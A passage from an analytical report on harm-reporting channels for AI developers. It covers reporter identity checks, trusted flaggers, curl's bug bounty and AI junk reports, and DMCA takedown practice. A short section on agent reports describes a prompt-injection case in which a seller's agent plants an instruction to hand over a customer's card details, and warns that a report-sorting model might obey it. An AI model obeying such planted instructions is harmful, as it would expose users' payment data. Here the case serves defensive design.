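Required fields and identity checks reduce junk and raise the valid share, which is the fraction of reports that turn out to describe a real problem the channel exists to handle. Suppose one in ten of the 12,000 weekly reports in the earlier illustration is valid, and an identity check stops 80% of the junk and 40% of the valid reports. (These rates are invented.) The team now gets 2,880 reports, a quarter of them valid, and its work falls from 2,000 hours a week to 480. Both changes look like improvements on a dashboard, but 480 people a week with a real problem have given up, even though a team of 60 had time to read their reports without the check.

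The case for the check is better in a surge. If 24,000 reports arrive in a week, 2,400 of them valid, a team that can complete 14,400 and takes them in order reads about 1,440 valid ones. With the check, only 5,760 reports arrive, and the team reads them all, also including 1,440 valid ones, but gets to them sooner. However, the company never receives the other 960 valid reports, which without the check would be in a backlog where better triage might still find the urgent ones.

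The 40% who give up are also unlikely to be a random sample. Someone hiding from a violent partner risks more by giving their name than a professional complainant does, and a confused or injured person is more likely to abandon a long form. The figures on Meta count clicks, not abandoned reports, so they don't show how large this effect is.

A developer also cannot assume that its own monitoring will catch what these people would have reported. Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, studied incidents in generative AI cloud services and found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them. Those were technical incidents, and harm that happens away from the screen, like the father's fainting, should be even harder for software to detect.

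EU law leaves some room for anonymity. Forms under Article 16 of the DSA must let reporters give a name and email address, with an exception for reports of sexual offences against children. EDPB (2026), a report by Europe's data protection board on its consultation about the DSA, records that some respondents welcomed the board's clarification that platforms should not have to identify people who report illegal content unless it is strictly necessary. The board adopted the final version of its guidance in September 2026 (EDPB, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026).

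For the public, then, a developer should ask for very little at first and request more once a reviewer sees that a report might be serious. It can confirm identity at the point where identity matters, for example before it releases personal data. This costs reviewers time on junk, which software can partly reduce. (Bug bounties have other deterrents, such as limits based on a reporter's record, but they suit people who report often.)

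### Private conversations and fear of retaliation

A report about a chatbot often needs to include part of a private conversation. Sidhu and colleagues want companies that monitor user data to obtain informed consent or anonymise the data rigorously. They also want companies to collect as little sensitive data as possible and document where it goes and how long it stays there, partly because attackers can sometimes undo anonymisation.

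On the report form, the person would choose which messages to send, see exactly what the company will receive, and decide separately whether the company may use them for training. But if they send only two messages, the reviewer won't see a delusion that grew over months. A reviewer who suspects a delusion like this can ask for the rest of the conversation and explain why, which is easier to agree to than sharing everything in advance.

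Consent is harder to obtain when the reporter is a relative of the user. A mother can describe what she saw on her adult son's phone, but she can't consent to a search of his account. The developer has to decide under its own published rules whether the danger justifies searching the account without his consent.

People who report harm may fear different consequences. A stalking victim fears the man she reports, because the company may notify him if it removes his content. The form could ask whether notifying him would put her at risk and, if she says yes, send the report to someone with the authority to delay or reword the notice. A user who asked a forbidden question and got a dangerous answer may fear that reporting it will lead to a ban. The developer could promise not to use a good-faith report as grounds for punishing the person who sent it, although it would still have to act on evidence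 of a planned attack.

Staff may fear losing their jobs if they report harm. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found explicit escalation or whistleblowing routes in four, those of Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven may have internal routes that their frameworks don't mention. Anthropic and xAI let employees report some concerns anonymously. Anonymous reporters, whether staff or members of the public, can still answer follow-up questions if the reference number and a password give them access to the report.

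Researchers risk legal action when they test a model, because the developer's terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" and testing can look like either. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbour, a commitment not to take legal action against good-faith researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's rules for testing. Longpre and his co-authors drafted legal language that companies can adopt. A developer gives up little by making this promise, which puts the burden of showing misconduct on the company. But a developer can't waive the rights of a pharmacy whose app the researcher tested, and it can't bind a prosecutor. A promise about lawsuits also leaves the developer free to close the researcher's account, so the policy should cover suspensions too.

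### Four queues

These needs are too different for one form. A developer could offer four entrances:

| Reporter | What the developer asks for at the start | What the reporter gets |
|---|---|---|
| Public | What happened, and whether anyone is in danger | No sign-in, optional anonymity, a human contact |
| Researchers | Steps to reproduce the flaw and how often it occurs | Safe harbour, news of the repair |
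| Trusted flaggers | Verified identity, reasons and evidence in an agreed format | Faster handling, as long as their record stays good |
| Automated agents | A person or company that answers for the agent, and full logs | A machine-readable receipt, a limit on volume |

Queues for different reporters should share one pool of reviewers wherever the work allows, to keep waits short. Staff also need to be able to move a report between queues, so that a teenager who fills out the researchers' form doesn't have to start again.

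Trusted flaggers are organisations whose reports a company handles first because someone has checked their expertise or record. The DSA made this a legal status, which national regulators award. Under Article 22, an applicant must show expertise in finding illegal content, independence from platforms, and diligent, accurate and objective reporting, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Trusted flaggers*. Platforms must give a trusted flagger's notices priority, but they still decide what to remove. By 6 November 2026 there were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states, according to Jahangir's *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (2026).

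Giving trusted flaggers priority would delay other reporters very little, which answers part of the objection that such queues favour the well connected. Trusted flaggers send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to the consumer organisation Euroconsumers (2026). At that share, prioritising them would add less than three seconds to the 50-minute average wait in the earlier single-reviewer model.

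The objection is stronger for selection. *Article 22 Digital Services Act* describes trusted flagging before the law as a voluntary, bilateral arrangement between platforms and the flaggers they chose to prioritise. According to the summary by Radel-Cormann (2026), *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*, a study for the Commission counted 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms, and found that they often admitted flaggers on reputation. Public criteria are an improvement, but an organisation still needs money and staff to meet them. The current list includes copyright holders and anti-piracy firms alongside child-protection hotlines. Euroconsumers has an interest in complaining that consumer groups are barely represented, but the concern is reasonable. People whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion may have no organisation to speak for them.

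A developer can address much of this by sorting reports by urgency first and treating a flagger's status only as evidence that the report is credible. A suicidal teenager's message would then go ahead of a film studio's complaint. Where Article 22 applies, the developer would have to reconcile this order with its duty to give flaggers priority. For private chats, where Article 22 may not apply, an outside body should choose the flaggers and publish how often each one turns out to be right, because a developer choosing its own would be tempted to pick friendly ones. The European Commission's guidelines, still a draft in mid-November 2026, take a similar approach, with public annual reports and procedures to suspend or revoke flagger status (*Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines*, 2026).

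Reports from government bodies need particular care. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek trusted-flagger status. Under the same proposal, Frontex could ask national authorities to order platforms to remove content or hand over user information. A coalition of 28 rights groups objected that platforms would treat its notices as disguised orders, as Jahangir reports. The Commission's own draft guidelines advise against giving the status to authorities that can issue removal orders. Frontex could only request such orders, but a nervous company might not distinguish its notices from orders. An AI developer holds private conversations as well as public posts, so it has even more reason to keep government orders out of the flaggers' queue and have lawyers review them separately.

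Automated agents are the newest kind of reporter. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) list incident reporting among the shared systems that agents will need, and envisage reports from agents as well as from people. Suppose a shopping agent negotiates with a seller's agent, which slips in an instruction to hand over the customer's card details. No person sees the exchange, so the shopping agent may be the only party able to report it, and it can send a complete log within seconds.

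An AI agent can send 10,000 logs, and one person can run many agents under invented names. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which means verifying a person or company and linking it to the agent. The identity need not be public, and an authorised party could hold it in case of a dispute. In a reporting queue, this would let the developer set one limit on everything an owner's agents send, and contact the owner when a log makes no sense.

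The developer should treat the logs as hazardous, because the shopping agent's report contains the planted instruction and a language model that sorts reports might follow it.

People who use a chatbot to write their own complaint belong in the public queue. Otherwise someone who struggles to write, or to write in English, would face identity checks designed for machines.

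## Rewards: what happened to bug bounties

Bug bounties began receiving large numbers of AI-written reports before most other channels did, and some of the people who run them have described the results in detail. In a bounty, a company or volunteer project lists the software it wants outsiders to test and the reward for a flaw of each severity. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, and the programme pays if its reviewers can confirm it. HackerOne, a company, hosts many of these programmes and scores each reporter's track record.

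Someone who sends a bad report loses only the time it took to write, which may be a minute with a language model. Reviewers spend much longer on it because they can't safely dismiss a security claim until they understand it.

The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs inside phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. The curl security team has seven members, some of whom may have only three hours a week for the project.

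### How curl's bounty ended

curl opened its bounty in April 2019. It paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, as Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI*. Over nearly seven years, reporters found 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit, and earned over $100,000. That is about $1,150 per vulnerability, which is cheap for software this widely used.

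For most of that time, junk was easy to spot. By around the end of 2023, the team had received 415 reports, of which 64 described real vulnerabilities and another 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. That is between six and seven reports for each vulnerability.

Junk reports then became more convincing. On 28 December 2023, someone reported a memory error in curl's code for WebSocket, a type of internet connection. The report was in good English, proposed a fix and came from a user with a decent score. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error, questioned the reporter repeatedly, and closed the case that afternoon because there was no error. A report in May 2025 included a record of a fake debugging session and attributed the problem to a function that did not exist in curl.

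In 2025 the share of curl reports that were valid fell from above 15% to below 5%, so the team read more than 20 reports for each real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours, according to Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*. If three people spend an hour each on a report, the team spends more than 60 person-hours for each real vulnerability. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, counted three or four reports a week, which is very few by an AI developer's standards but was enough to wear the team out.

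The rewards ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg blamed AI-generated junk, but also people who argued at length that their finding was critical and never helped fix anything.

Stenberg moved reporting to GitHub, which hosts curl's code, and moved it back to HackerOne a month later. GitHub sent complete reports out by ordinary email and gave the team no way to label junk, publish rejected reports or discuss a case without the reporter seeing the discussion. He also rejected email because it is hard to see which of many parallel cases are still open. An AI developer that runs its harm-reporting channel from a mailbox will have the same problem with far more cases.

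### The second flood

Reports to curl dropped off in February and came back in March, with much better quality. By April, curl was getting about twice as many as in 2025, and 15–16% were real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Because the valid share had also tripled, real vulnerabilities were arriving about six times as fast.

By late May, more than one report came in each day. Stenberg, who normally works 50-hour weeks, was working more than ever, and his wife told him she was worried. He spent almost all of his working time on reports. For each one he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the flaw got in and write a public advisory.

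The team then took all of July off from vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and the posts around it, describes how this worked well for the maintainers, who rested and caught up on neglected work. One report arrived by email anyway, and he ignored it. He admitted that nobody could yet know whether attackers had benefited. curl could take this risk because nearly all its recent vulnerabilities had been minor. An AI developer can't assume the same of reports from people who may be in danger. Even curl had to bring its next release forward in September because of one report of a high-severity flaw, the first since 2023.

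For a stretch in October, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Since 26 October, reporters have had to file anything of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess and fix it. Stenberg (2026) notes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. He concedes that attackers will see the flaws slightly earlier and that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share that work. AI developers could also require public filing for some minor flaws, but a harm report often contains someone's private conversation.

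So curl's channel failed twice, for different reasons. In 2025 the team spent its time proving that reported flaws did not exist. In 2026 most reports described something real, but the team couldn't assess and repair it all. Ending the rewards could make a big difference only to the first problem.

### Did the money attract the junk?

In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had practically disappeared at curl since the spring. The timing alone doesn't show why. The most obvious explanation is that curl stopped paying for reports, but it also changed platforms the previous winter, and AI tools improved a lot.

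Some evidence suggests that bounties alone don't cause a flood of reports, and that a flood can happen without them. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the four quarters before curl's rewards ended, its report volume rose sharply while the others' stayed flat or fell slightly. When Stenberg spoke at the FOSDEM conference in February, an audience member said that their project's reports had risen 600% even though it had never had a bounty.

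Node.js had more trouble than HackerOne's comparison suggests. Its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) describes a significant increase in low-quality reports, which exceeded what the team could handle over the 2025 holidays. Both accounts can be true if the total number of reports stayed level while their quality dropped, or if the surge came too late to show in the quarterly figures.

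The best evidence that payment matters comes from Google. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty, which covers software such as the Go programming language. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". That same autumn, curl, which paid nothing, was receiving hardly any junk, although its reporters had access to the same improved AI tools. Two programmes are a small sample, and they differ in other ways, but payment does seem to attract junk strongly.

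The curl project doesn't seem to have lost its good reporters by ending payment. By mid-March none of them had questioned the lack of a reward, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*.

Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying for bug reports for much the same reason as curl. It told researchers in an email that generic AI reports made it hard to identify good reports, according to ph00lt0's post of the email, *Nextcloud stops bug bounty program due to increase of low-effort AI-generated reports*. Researchers can still report flaws through its HackerOne programme, but unpaid, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

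The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded pool that paid rewards for several open-source projects, including curl, had a different problem. HackerOne paused new submissions to it on 27 March 2026. In its notice, HackerOne said that AI-assisted research is finding flaws faster and more widely, and raised the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. It did not mention junk reports. The pool had put 80% of its rewards towards finding flaws and 20% towards fixing them. The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, a volunteer project that has no bounty budget of its own but still accepts reports.

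### More findings than repairs

In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. They came from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches open-source code for flaws at a project's request. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not even bugs.
- 1 was completely wrong, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

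Forty-one of the 45 findings therefore identified a real problem, which is excellent by the standards of 2025. Thirteen days after the email, the team hadn't dealt with 11 of them, and nobody had analysed another 23 ordinary bugs from the same delivery. Stenberg is grateful for the help but says it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

In April, contributors to more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal Mastodon poll that they were also getting more and better reports. People who had seen this change were probably the most likely to answer, so the poll doesn't show how common it is. Stenberg expected some projects to struggle with the growing backlog unless they found more maintainers.

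Assessing a vulnerability report often takes longer than writing the patch. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that assessment takes hours to days per report, and that better reports take longer. He also quotes an example from Contrast Security, a security company, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each cost $128,000, before any fixes. Few people know the system well enough to judge whether a finding matters, and a company can't hire many of them in a week.

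Some reporters do part of this work. Engineers at Aisle, a firm with its own AI tools for finding flaws, have found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities and written several dozen changes to its code. Stenberg (2026) has only praise for them in *A curl audit by Aisle*.

### Why reporters don't check their own claims

Long before language models could write a bug report, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, worked out why bounties attract bad ones. In their model, a reporter spends time *t* looking for flaws and time *v* checking what turned up. Looking produces D(t) suspected flaws, and a share Φ of them are real. Checking settles I(v) of them. The reporter discards those that prove false and sends in everything else, including whatever is still unchecked. The company therefore receives:

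- ΦD(t) valid reports
- (1 − Φ)(D(t) − I(v)) invalid reports

If the company pays a bounty *b* for each valid report and the reporter's time is worth W an hour, the reporter gains:

bΦD(t) − W(t + v)

In this formula, checking time *v* only lowers the reporter's return. The company pays for real flaws whether or not the reporter checked the reports first, so a reporter who only wants money doesn't check them. The company then has to spend time reading every invalid report.

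Suppose a reporter has 100 suspected flaws, 20 of them real. Without a filter, the company has to read all 100. If the company accepts reports only from people whose reports are at least 50% valid, the reporter has to check 75 of the 100, which on average confirms 15 real flaws and eliminates 60 false ones. The reporter then submits the 15 confirmed flaws and the 25 unchecked ones, of which 5 are real. The company still receives all 20 real flaws but reads 40 reports instead of 100.

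Laszka and colleagues compared this minimum valid share with a cap on each person's reports and with a charge for every invalid report, which a higher bounty can offset. They call the charge a "validation reward". Under it, the reporter keeps checking until another hour of checking saves less in charges than the hour is worth. The table gives the gain in the company's net benefit, compared with a bounty that has no filter:

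| Policy | All reporters good at checking | Some good, some poor |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum valid share | 70% | 31% |
| Cap on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Charge per invalid report | 69% | 52% |

The charge works best when reporters differ because each can check as much as is worthwhile for them, whereas a minimum share holds everyone to the same standard. A cap is the riskiest filter because setting it slightly too tight can leave the company worse off than having no filter. The percentages come from a numerical example with invented values, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages themselves.

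curl's experience contradicts the model on one important point. With a bounty of zero, the model predicts that nobody looks for flaws, yet curl's reports doubled. Reporters may want credit, customers or simply safer software, and AI has cut the time it takes to look.

The model also gives every valid report the same average value to the company, but at curl, another minor flaw is worth less when the team already has a dozen to fix. Once a report is worth less than the bounty plus the cost of processing it, the company loses money by rewarding it, even if no one submits junk.

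### Which filters work

HackerOne has the most encouraging figure for any filter. Before 2015, 54% of submissions on its platform were invalid. The company then let programmes require a minimum track record from reporters and limit how many reports each person could send. According to Laszka and colleagues, HackerOne said these measures had cut the invalid share to around 25%. The company was describing its own product, and the figure predates language models.

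Requiring reporters to have a track record excludes newcomers. Node.js first required a good HackerOne score, and from 19 February 2026 newcomers without a score couldn't report through HackerOne at all. They had to contact the security team through a chat group instead. Researchers may tolerate this, but a mother reporting what a chatbot told her son will probably only ever file one report, so she would have no track record.

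Bans and lower scores do little against people with no good record to lose, because they can open a new account. A cap has the same weakness unless the programme ties it to a verified person or company. Stenberg also tried public shaming, which helped somewhat.

The curl project asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Honest answers would no longer help curl decide which reports to reject, because all of the hundreds it received in the months before October 2026 involved AI to some extent, including every report of a real vulnerability.

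Many people support requiring a deposit that the reporter gets back if the report is valid, but curl has not tried it. If an unchecked report has a 5% chance of earning $500, a deposit of about $26 is enough to make the reporter lose money on average. But a reporter who imagines the same chance of winning $10,000 would still risk $500. Stenberg declined to require deposits because international payments and disputes create work, and because a fee would put off some people with genuine findings. Charging a fee to use a public harm form would be indefensible.

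Proof is a better filter, provided that someone or something runs it. The fake debugging session in 2025 would have passed any test that only required a report to include evidence. Google told researchers in 2026 that the best reports contain little besides a reproducer (a file or program that triggers the flaw), according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. A machine can run a reproducer before any person reads the report. Similarly, curl requires proposed code changes to pass about 200 automated checks before anyone spends time on them.

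Even so, proof has two limits. In March 2026, Google began to demand stronger evidence from its open-source reporters, such as a reproduction in its automated testing service, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). It still froze the programme six months later. A reproducer also can't establish whether the flaw it demonstrates matters. Anthropic's 45 findings for curl came with reproducers, but only five were vulnerabilities.

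Paying for fixes addresses the shortage of repair work directly. After the freeze, one of the places Google sent researchers was its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. But bad patches also take time to review. In January 2026 Stenberg wrote that AI-written code changes were not a problem for curl. By October there were so many, of such mixed quality, that the team limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time. A large reward for patches could shift the excess submissions from bug reports to patches.

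### AI developers' bounties

AI developers have kept their safety bounties narrow, which should spare them many junk reports. Anthropic screens applicants before they can try for the $35,000, and a claimed universal jailbreak is easy to test automatically against a fixed list of forbidden questions. OpenAI requires an attack on an agent to work at least half the time, which serves a similar purpose. Google avoids the problem by excluding jailbreaks.

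According to SecurityWeek, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by October 2025, compared with $17.1 million for flaws of all kinds during 2025. Outsiders cannot tell from either figure whether Gemini became safer. They would need the developer to publish how many valid reports it received, how many of the flaws it fixed and how long the fixes took. The curl project goes further and publishes the reports themselves, including rejected ones, once it has dealt with them. An AI developer could do the same for flaw reports that reveal no private data or dangerous method.

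Narrow scope does not address the second failure. A model may also be harder to fix than curl, because a filter that stops one jailbreak may miss a reworded version, whereas a patch to curl can remove a flaw permanently. If AI tools become as good at finding jailbreaks as at finding bugs in code, a developer could receive more valid reports in a month than its engineers can act on in a year.

OpenAI's occasional private campaigns are sensible in this respect, because the company can fix what one campaign found before holding the next. An open-ended bounty needs a repair budget that grows with the number of valid reports. The Internet Bug Bounty's split of 80% for finding bugs and 20% for fixing them now looks backwards. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, so most of the money for fixing would have to go to the developer's own staff. But a bounty could pay researchers extra for work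 that speeds up repairs, such as writing test prompts that show whether a fix still works when a request is reworded.

Payment makes less sense for reports from the public. People who have been harmed, or who are frightened for someone else, already have a reason to write. A reward would also attract invented stories, which take seconds to produce and which a reviewer often can't test by running a prompt. The money would be better spent on reviewers who reply to the people who send reports.

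## Removal on request: what happened to notice and takedown

A web host in the United States that wrongly rejects a copyright complaint can lose an expensive lawsuit. Under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law behind American notice and takedown, a host keeps its protection from such lawsuits only if it removes material after a valid complaint. In 2025 Congress passed a similar law for intimate images, including ones made with AI, so the DMCA's record gives AI developers some idea of what to expect.

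### From complaint to restoration

Suppose a critic posts a video review that includes 30 seconds of a film, and an agent for the studio objects. The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent sends the host a notice that identifies the film, gives the video's location and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
2. The host removes the video promptly and tells the critic.
3. The critic can send a counter-notice, with a name and address, which the host forwards to the agent.
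4. The studio then has ten business days to sue. If it does, the video stays down while the case runs.
5. If the studio doesn't sue, the host puts the video back within 14 business days of the counter-notice.

Some large services remove material within minutes of a notice, but a critic whose video is removed waits at least two weeks to get it back, even if they follow the procedure correctly. Search engines don't have to tell a website's owner when they remove a link to it, so the owner may never learn of the removal and have a chance to contest it.

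The host could refuse to remove the review, because the fair use doctrine in American copyright law permits some copying for criticism and similar purposes. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) explain in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* why hosts seldom refuse. Damages for infringement can reach $150,000 per work. Suppose the host thinks the review is 95% likely to be lawful and expects a studio to sue over one refusal in ten. The expected loss from leaving the review up is then 5% × 10% × $150,000, or $750 before legal fees, which is more than most videos earn a host.

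The host risks almost nothing by removing the video. The critic could sue, but would have to meet a high legal standard, and the host's terms of service usually limit its liability. The agent also risks little. Anyone harmed by a false notice must show that the sender knowingly misrepresented the facts, and can recover only proven losses. The only statement the sender makes under penalty of perjury is that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner.

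Four of the services that Urban and colleagues questioned granted every takedown request. Another, which had a board to review borderline cases, described each refusal as "betting the company".

### What the requests contained

For the first part of their research, Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices, all in confidence. For the rest they used Lumen, an archive at Harvard to which Google and a few other companies voluntarily send copies of the removal requests they receive. The researchers and a team of law students checked two random samples by hand:

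| | All requests | Google Image Search only |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the archive, May to October 2013 | 108 million | 33,409 |
| Requests checked | 1,826 | 1,732 |
| Usual sender | An agent using software | An individual or small business |
| Questionable requests | 28.4% | 70.2% |

In the main sample, 4.2% of requests targeted the wrong work. A music trade body looking for songs by the singer Usher reported a film called *The House of Usher*. An agent for Microsoft reported page 397 of some search results, which listed television episodes and no Microsoft software. Across the whole archive, one enforcement firm sent over 57,000 requests about file-sharing sites that had shut down in 2012.

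If the 4.2% holds for the whole archive, about 4.5 million requests had the wrong target. Urban and colleagues put the range at 2 to 7 million because they applied a single margin of error to all their results. A margin calculated for such a small share would narrow the range to roughly 3.5 to 5.5 million.

Most of the other questionable requests were less clear-cut. In 15.4% of the sample, the request may not have met the law's requirements, usually because it didn't properly identify the original work or the alleged copy. Another 7.3% targeted remixes, cover versions and other material that might count as fair use. Some requests had several problems. "Questionable" means that a person should have looked at the request, and many of these removals may have been correct. But the reviewers couldn't examine the material in 26% of cases, mostly because it was gone, and they gave those senders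 the benefit of the doubt.

The image-search requests came mainly from people rather than software, and one woman, whom Urban and colleagues call Ella Miller, sent 52.9% of them. She was in a dispute over modelling photographs, but most of her notices targeted written posts for being defamatory or threatening in her view, complaints that copyright law doesn't cover. She may have had a real grievance and used the copyright form because it got things removed. An AI developer that offers a quick remedy for one kind of harm should expect people to use it for other kinds too. Excluding her requests, 36.8% of the image-search requests were still questionable, so the other individuals and small firms did no better than the software.

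### How automated complaints led to automated removal

Urban and colleagues sorted the services into three groups. Most are "DMCA Classic" services, where staff still read the notices. According to WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016), these services commonly receive dozens or hundreds of notices a year, and their operations resemble those that handle complaints about defamation and hate speech. "DMCA Auto" services receive far too many notices to read, so they use software to process them and send a few unusual ones to a person. "DMCA Plus" services do more than the law requires. Some filter uploads before anyone complains, and others let selected senders delete files themselves. One enforcement firm could do this at 18 file-hosting services.

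Only nine of the 29 services used any Auto or Plus measures, but they included some of the dominant companies in their fields. These services had usually adopted the measures under pressure. Copyright owners hired agents whose software could find copies and send notices by the hundred thousand. Services couldn't read them all, but ignoring a valid notice can make a service liable for what it leaves up, so they automated removal. Once removal was automatic, an agent could send another million notices cheaply and had little reason to check them, since nobody penalised mistakes.

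Platforms remove material in response to copyright notices that nobody has read, while bug bounties pay nothing for unread reports. An AI developer should decide separately for each kind of harm what happens to reports that no one has time to read.

In the main sample, over 95% of the requests came from members of Google's programme for trusted senders, yet more than a quarter of the sample was questionable. A developer therefore can't rely only on a trusted flagger's good record at admission. It needs to keep checking a random sample of each flagger's reports, including those its software would accept without review.

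### Why few people objected

Counter-notices are supposed to correct wrongful removals, but only one of the services and senders in the study dealt with more than a handful a year. Many services received none, including some that handled thousands of notices.

Services gave several reasons why users may not contest a takedown. Most users know little about copyright, and the notice reads like a threat from a large company's lawyers. A user who objects risks a lawsuit and has to give the other side a name and address. One service knew of cases in which allegedly abusive men had filed complaints about their ex-wives' pictures to try to get the women's current addresses. It suggested letting people contest a complaint through a proxy, without revealing who they were. The two-week delay also makes some objections pointless, especially before an election. YouTube removed several of John McCain's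 commercials during the 2008 presidential campaign.

Copyright owners complain about counter-notices too, because pirates abroad can send false ones with little fear of a lawsuit. One owner sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two corrected the owner's errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites.

Counter-notices are not rare on YouTube. In 2025 uploaders contested 9.9% of removals made through the public complaint form, sending about 267,000 counter-notices, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. YouTube probably didn't forward most of these to the complainant, since it forwarded only 21% of counter-notices in the second half of 2023. It rejected most of the rest because they lacked a legally required detail, such as an address, or didn't explain the uploader's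 right to use the material. Some of those uploaders had no such right, but others may have had a good case and filled in the form badly.

Low dispute rates are hard to interpret. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploads with files that copyright owners supply, and it made 2.5 billion claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 0.5% of them and won about two-thirds of those disputes. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that the low rate doesn't show that the system is accurate, because creators feel pressured not to dispute claims. People with a strong case are also more likely to object, so we can't assume that two-thirds of the undisputed claims were wrong too. Anthropic's figures on ban appeals require the same caution. To find out how often a company is wrong, somebody has to review a random sample of uncontested decisions.

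### Objections to the study

Supporters of copyright owners criticized the study soon after it appeared. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, Madigan and Hartline (2016) point out that 99.8% of the archived requests concerned Google's web search. Removing a search result hides a link but leaves the file online, and a search engine has no uploader to notify. Urban and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages can't be extended to all notices, and the percentages are weak evidence about sites that host users' posts. Their explanation of why services remove so much is better supported, because it comes from interviews with many kinds of service.

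Madigan and Hartline also consider "questionable" an exaggeration. They are right that a remix isn't automatically fair use. Their other argument is that Google complied with 97.5% of requests, but that doesn't show the requests were valid, because a company that removes nearly everything would comply with invalid ones too.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects to the study's funding. Urban and colleagues disclose that Google gave money to The American Assembly, where Karaganis worked, and that the Sloan Foundation also paid for the research. They say that neither funder directed the work or saw the results before publication. The critique accepts this but finds the conclusions suspiciously convenient for Google. The recommendations do lean against notice senders. They would require senders to swear that their claims are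 accurate, end the ten-day wait before restoration and make it easier to win damages for false notices. The mismatches are harder to attribute to bias, because the study cites individual notices that readers can look up in Lumen.

The Nova critique makes two better points. Urban and colleagues didn't interview anyone who had received a notice, so the evidence about users' fears is second-hand. They also paid little attention to owners who need to send many notices because they get one copy removed and find another the next day.

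### Volume and deliberate abuse today

In 2025 Google Search received over five billion removal requests, about 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. More than 3.2 billion came from Link-Busters, a firm that works for book publishers. TorrentFreak thinks the firm has a good record because it concentrates on a few pirate libraries. Google removed 54% of the reported links. Another 35% weren't in its index yet, and Google blocked them in advance. It decided not to act on about 3%.

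Bing accepted 99.71% of the 255 million links in valid-looking requests in the first half of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Copyright removal requests*. If 4.2% of those links had the wrong target, as in the 2013 sample, about 10.7 million would be mistakes, nearly 15 times the number Bing rejected. Senders may have become more accurate since 2013, but the acceptance rate can't show whether they have.

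Some false requests are deliberate. YouTube counts a request as abuse if its reviewers think that the sender is probably lying about owning the copyright. In 2025 this applied to over 6% of removal requests through the public form. YouTube describes four common types of abuser:

- impersonators, who use a fake name or email address;
- "reputation managers", who want to remove criticism;
- competitors;
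- "backdaters", who pretend to have published the material first.

The trade magazine Press Gazette has itself been a target. In June 2026 Google removed one of its articles, about the casino marketing company Clickout Media, from search results after someone claimed that it copied a Reddit post. Waugh (2026) reports in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that the post was about something else. Techdirt describes another notice, which claimed that a Press Gazette investigation copied an unrelated article in The Verge. Google restored both Press Gazette articles within days but never told the magazine it had removed them. Nobody has established who sent the notices. Waugh found freelancers offering takedowns for as little as €20 per request.

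According to research that Waugh cites, about 100 reviewers at Google deal with over a million requests a day. Reading them all would give each reviewer about three seconds per request in an eight-hour day. Hiring more reviewers can't solve this unless software first picks out the suspicious requests. The services in the 2016 study described a first-time sender as one warning sign. Since most people who report harm from a chatbot are first-time senders, a developer should use this sign only to decide which requests a person checks.

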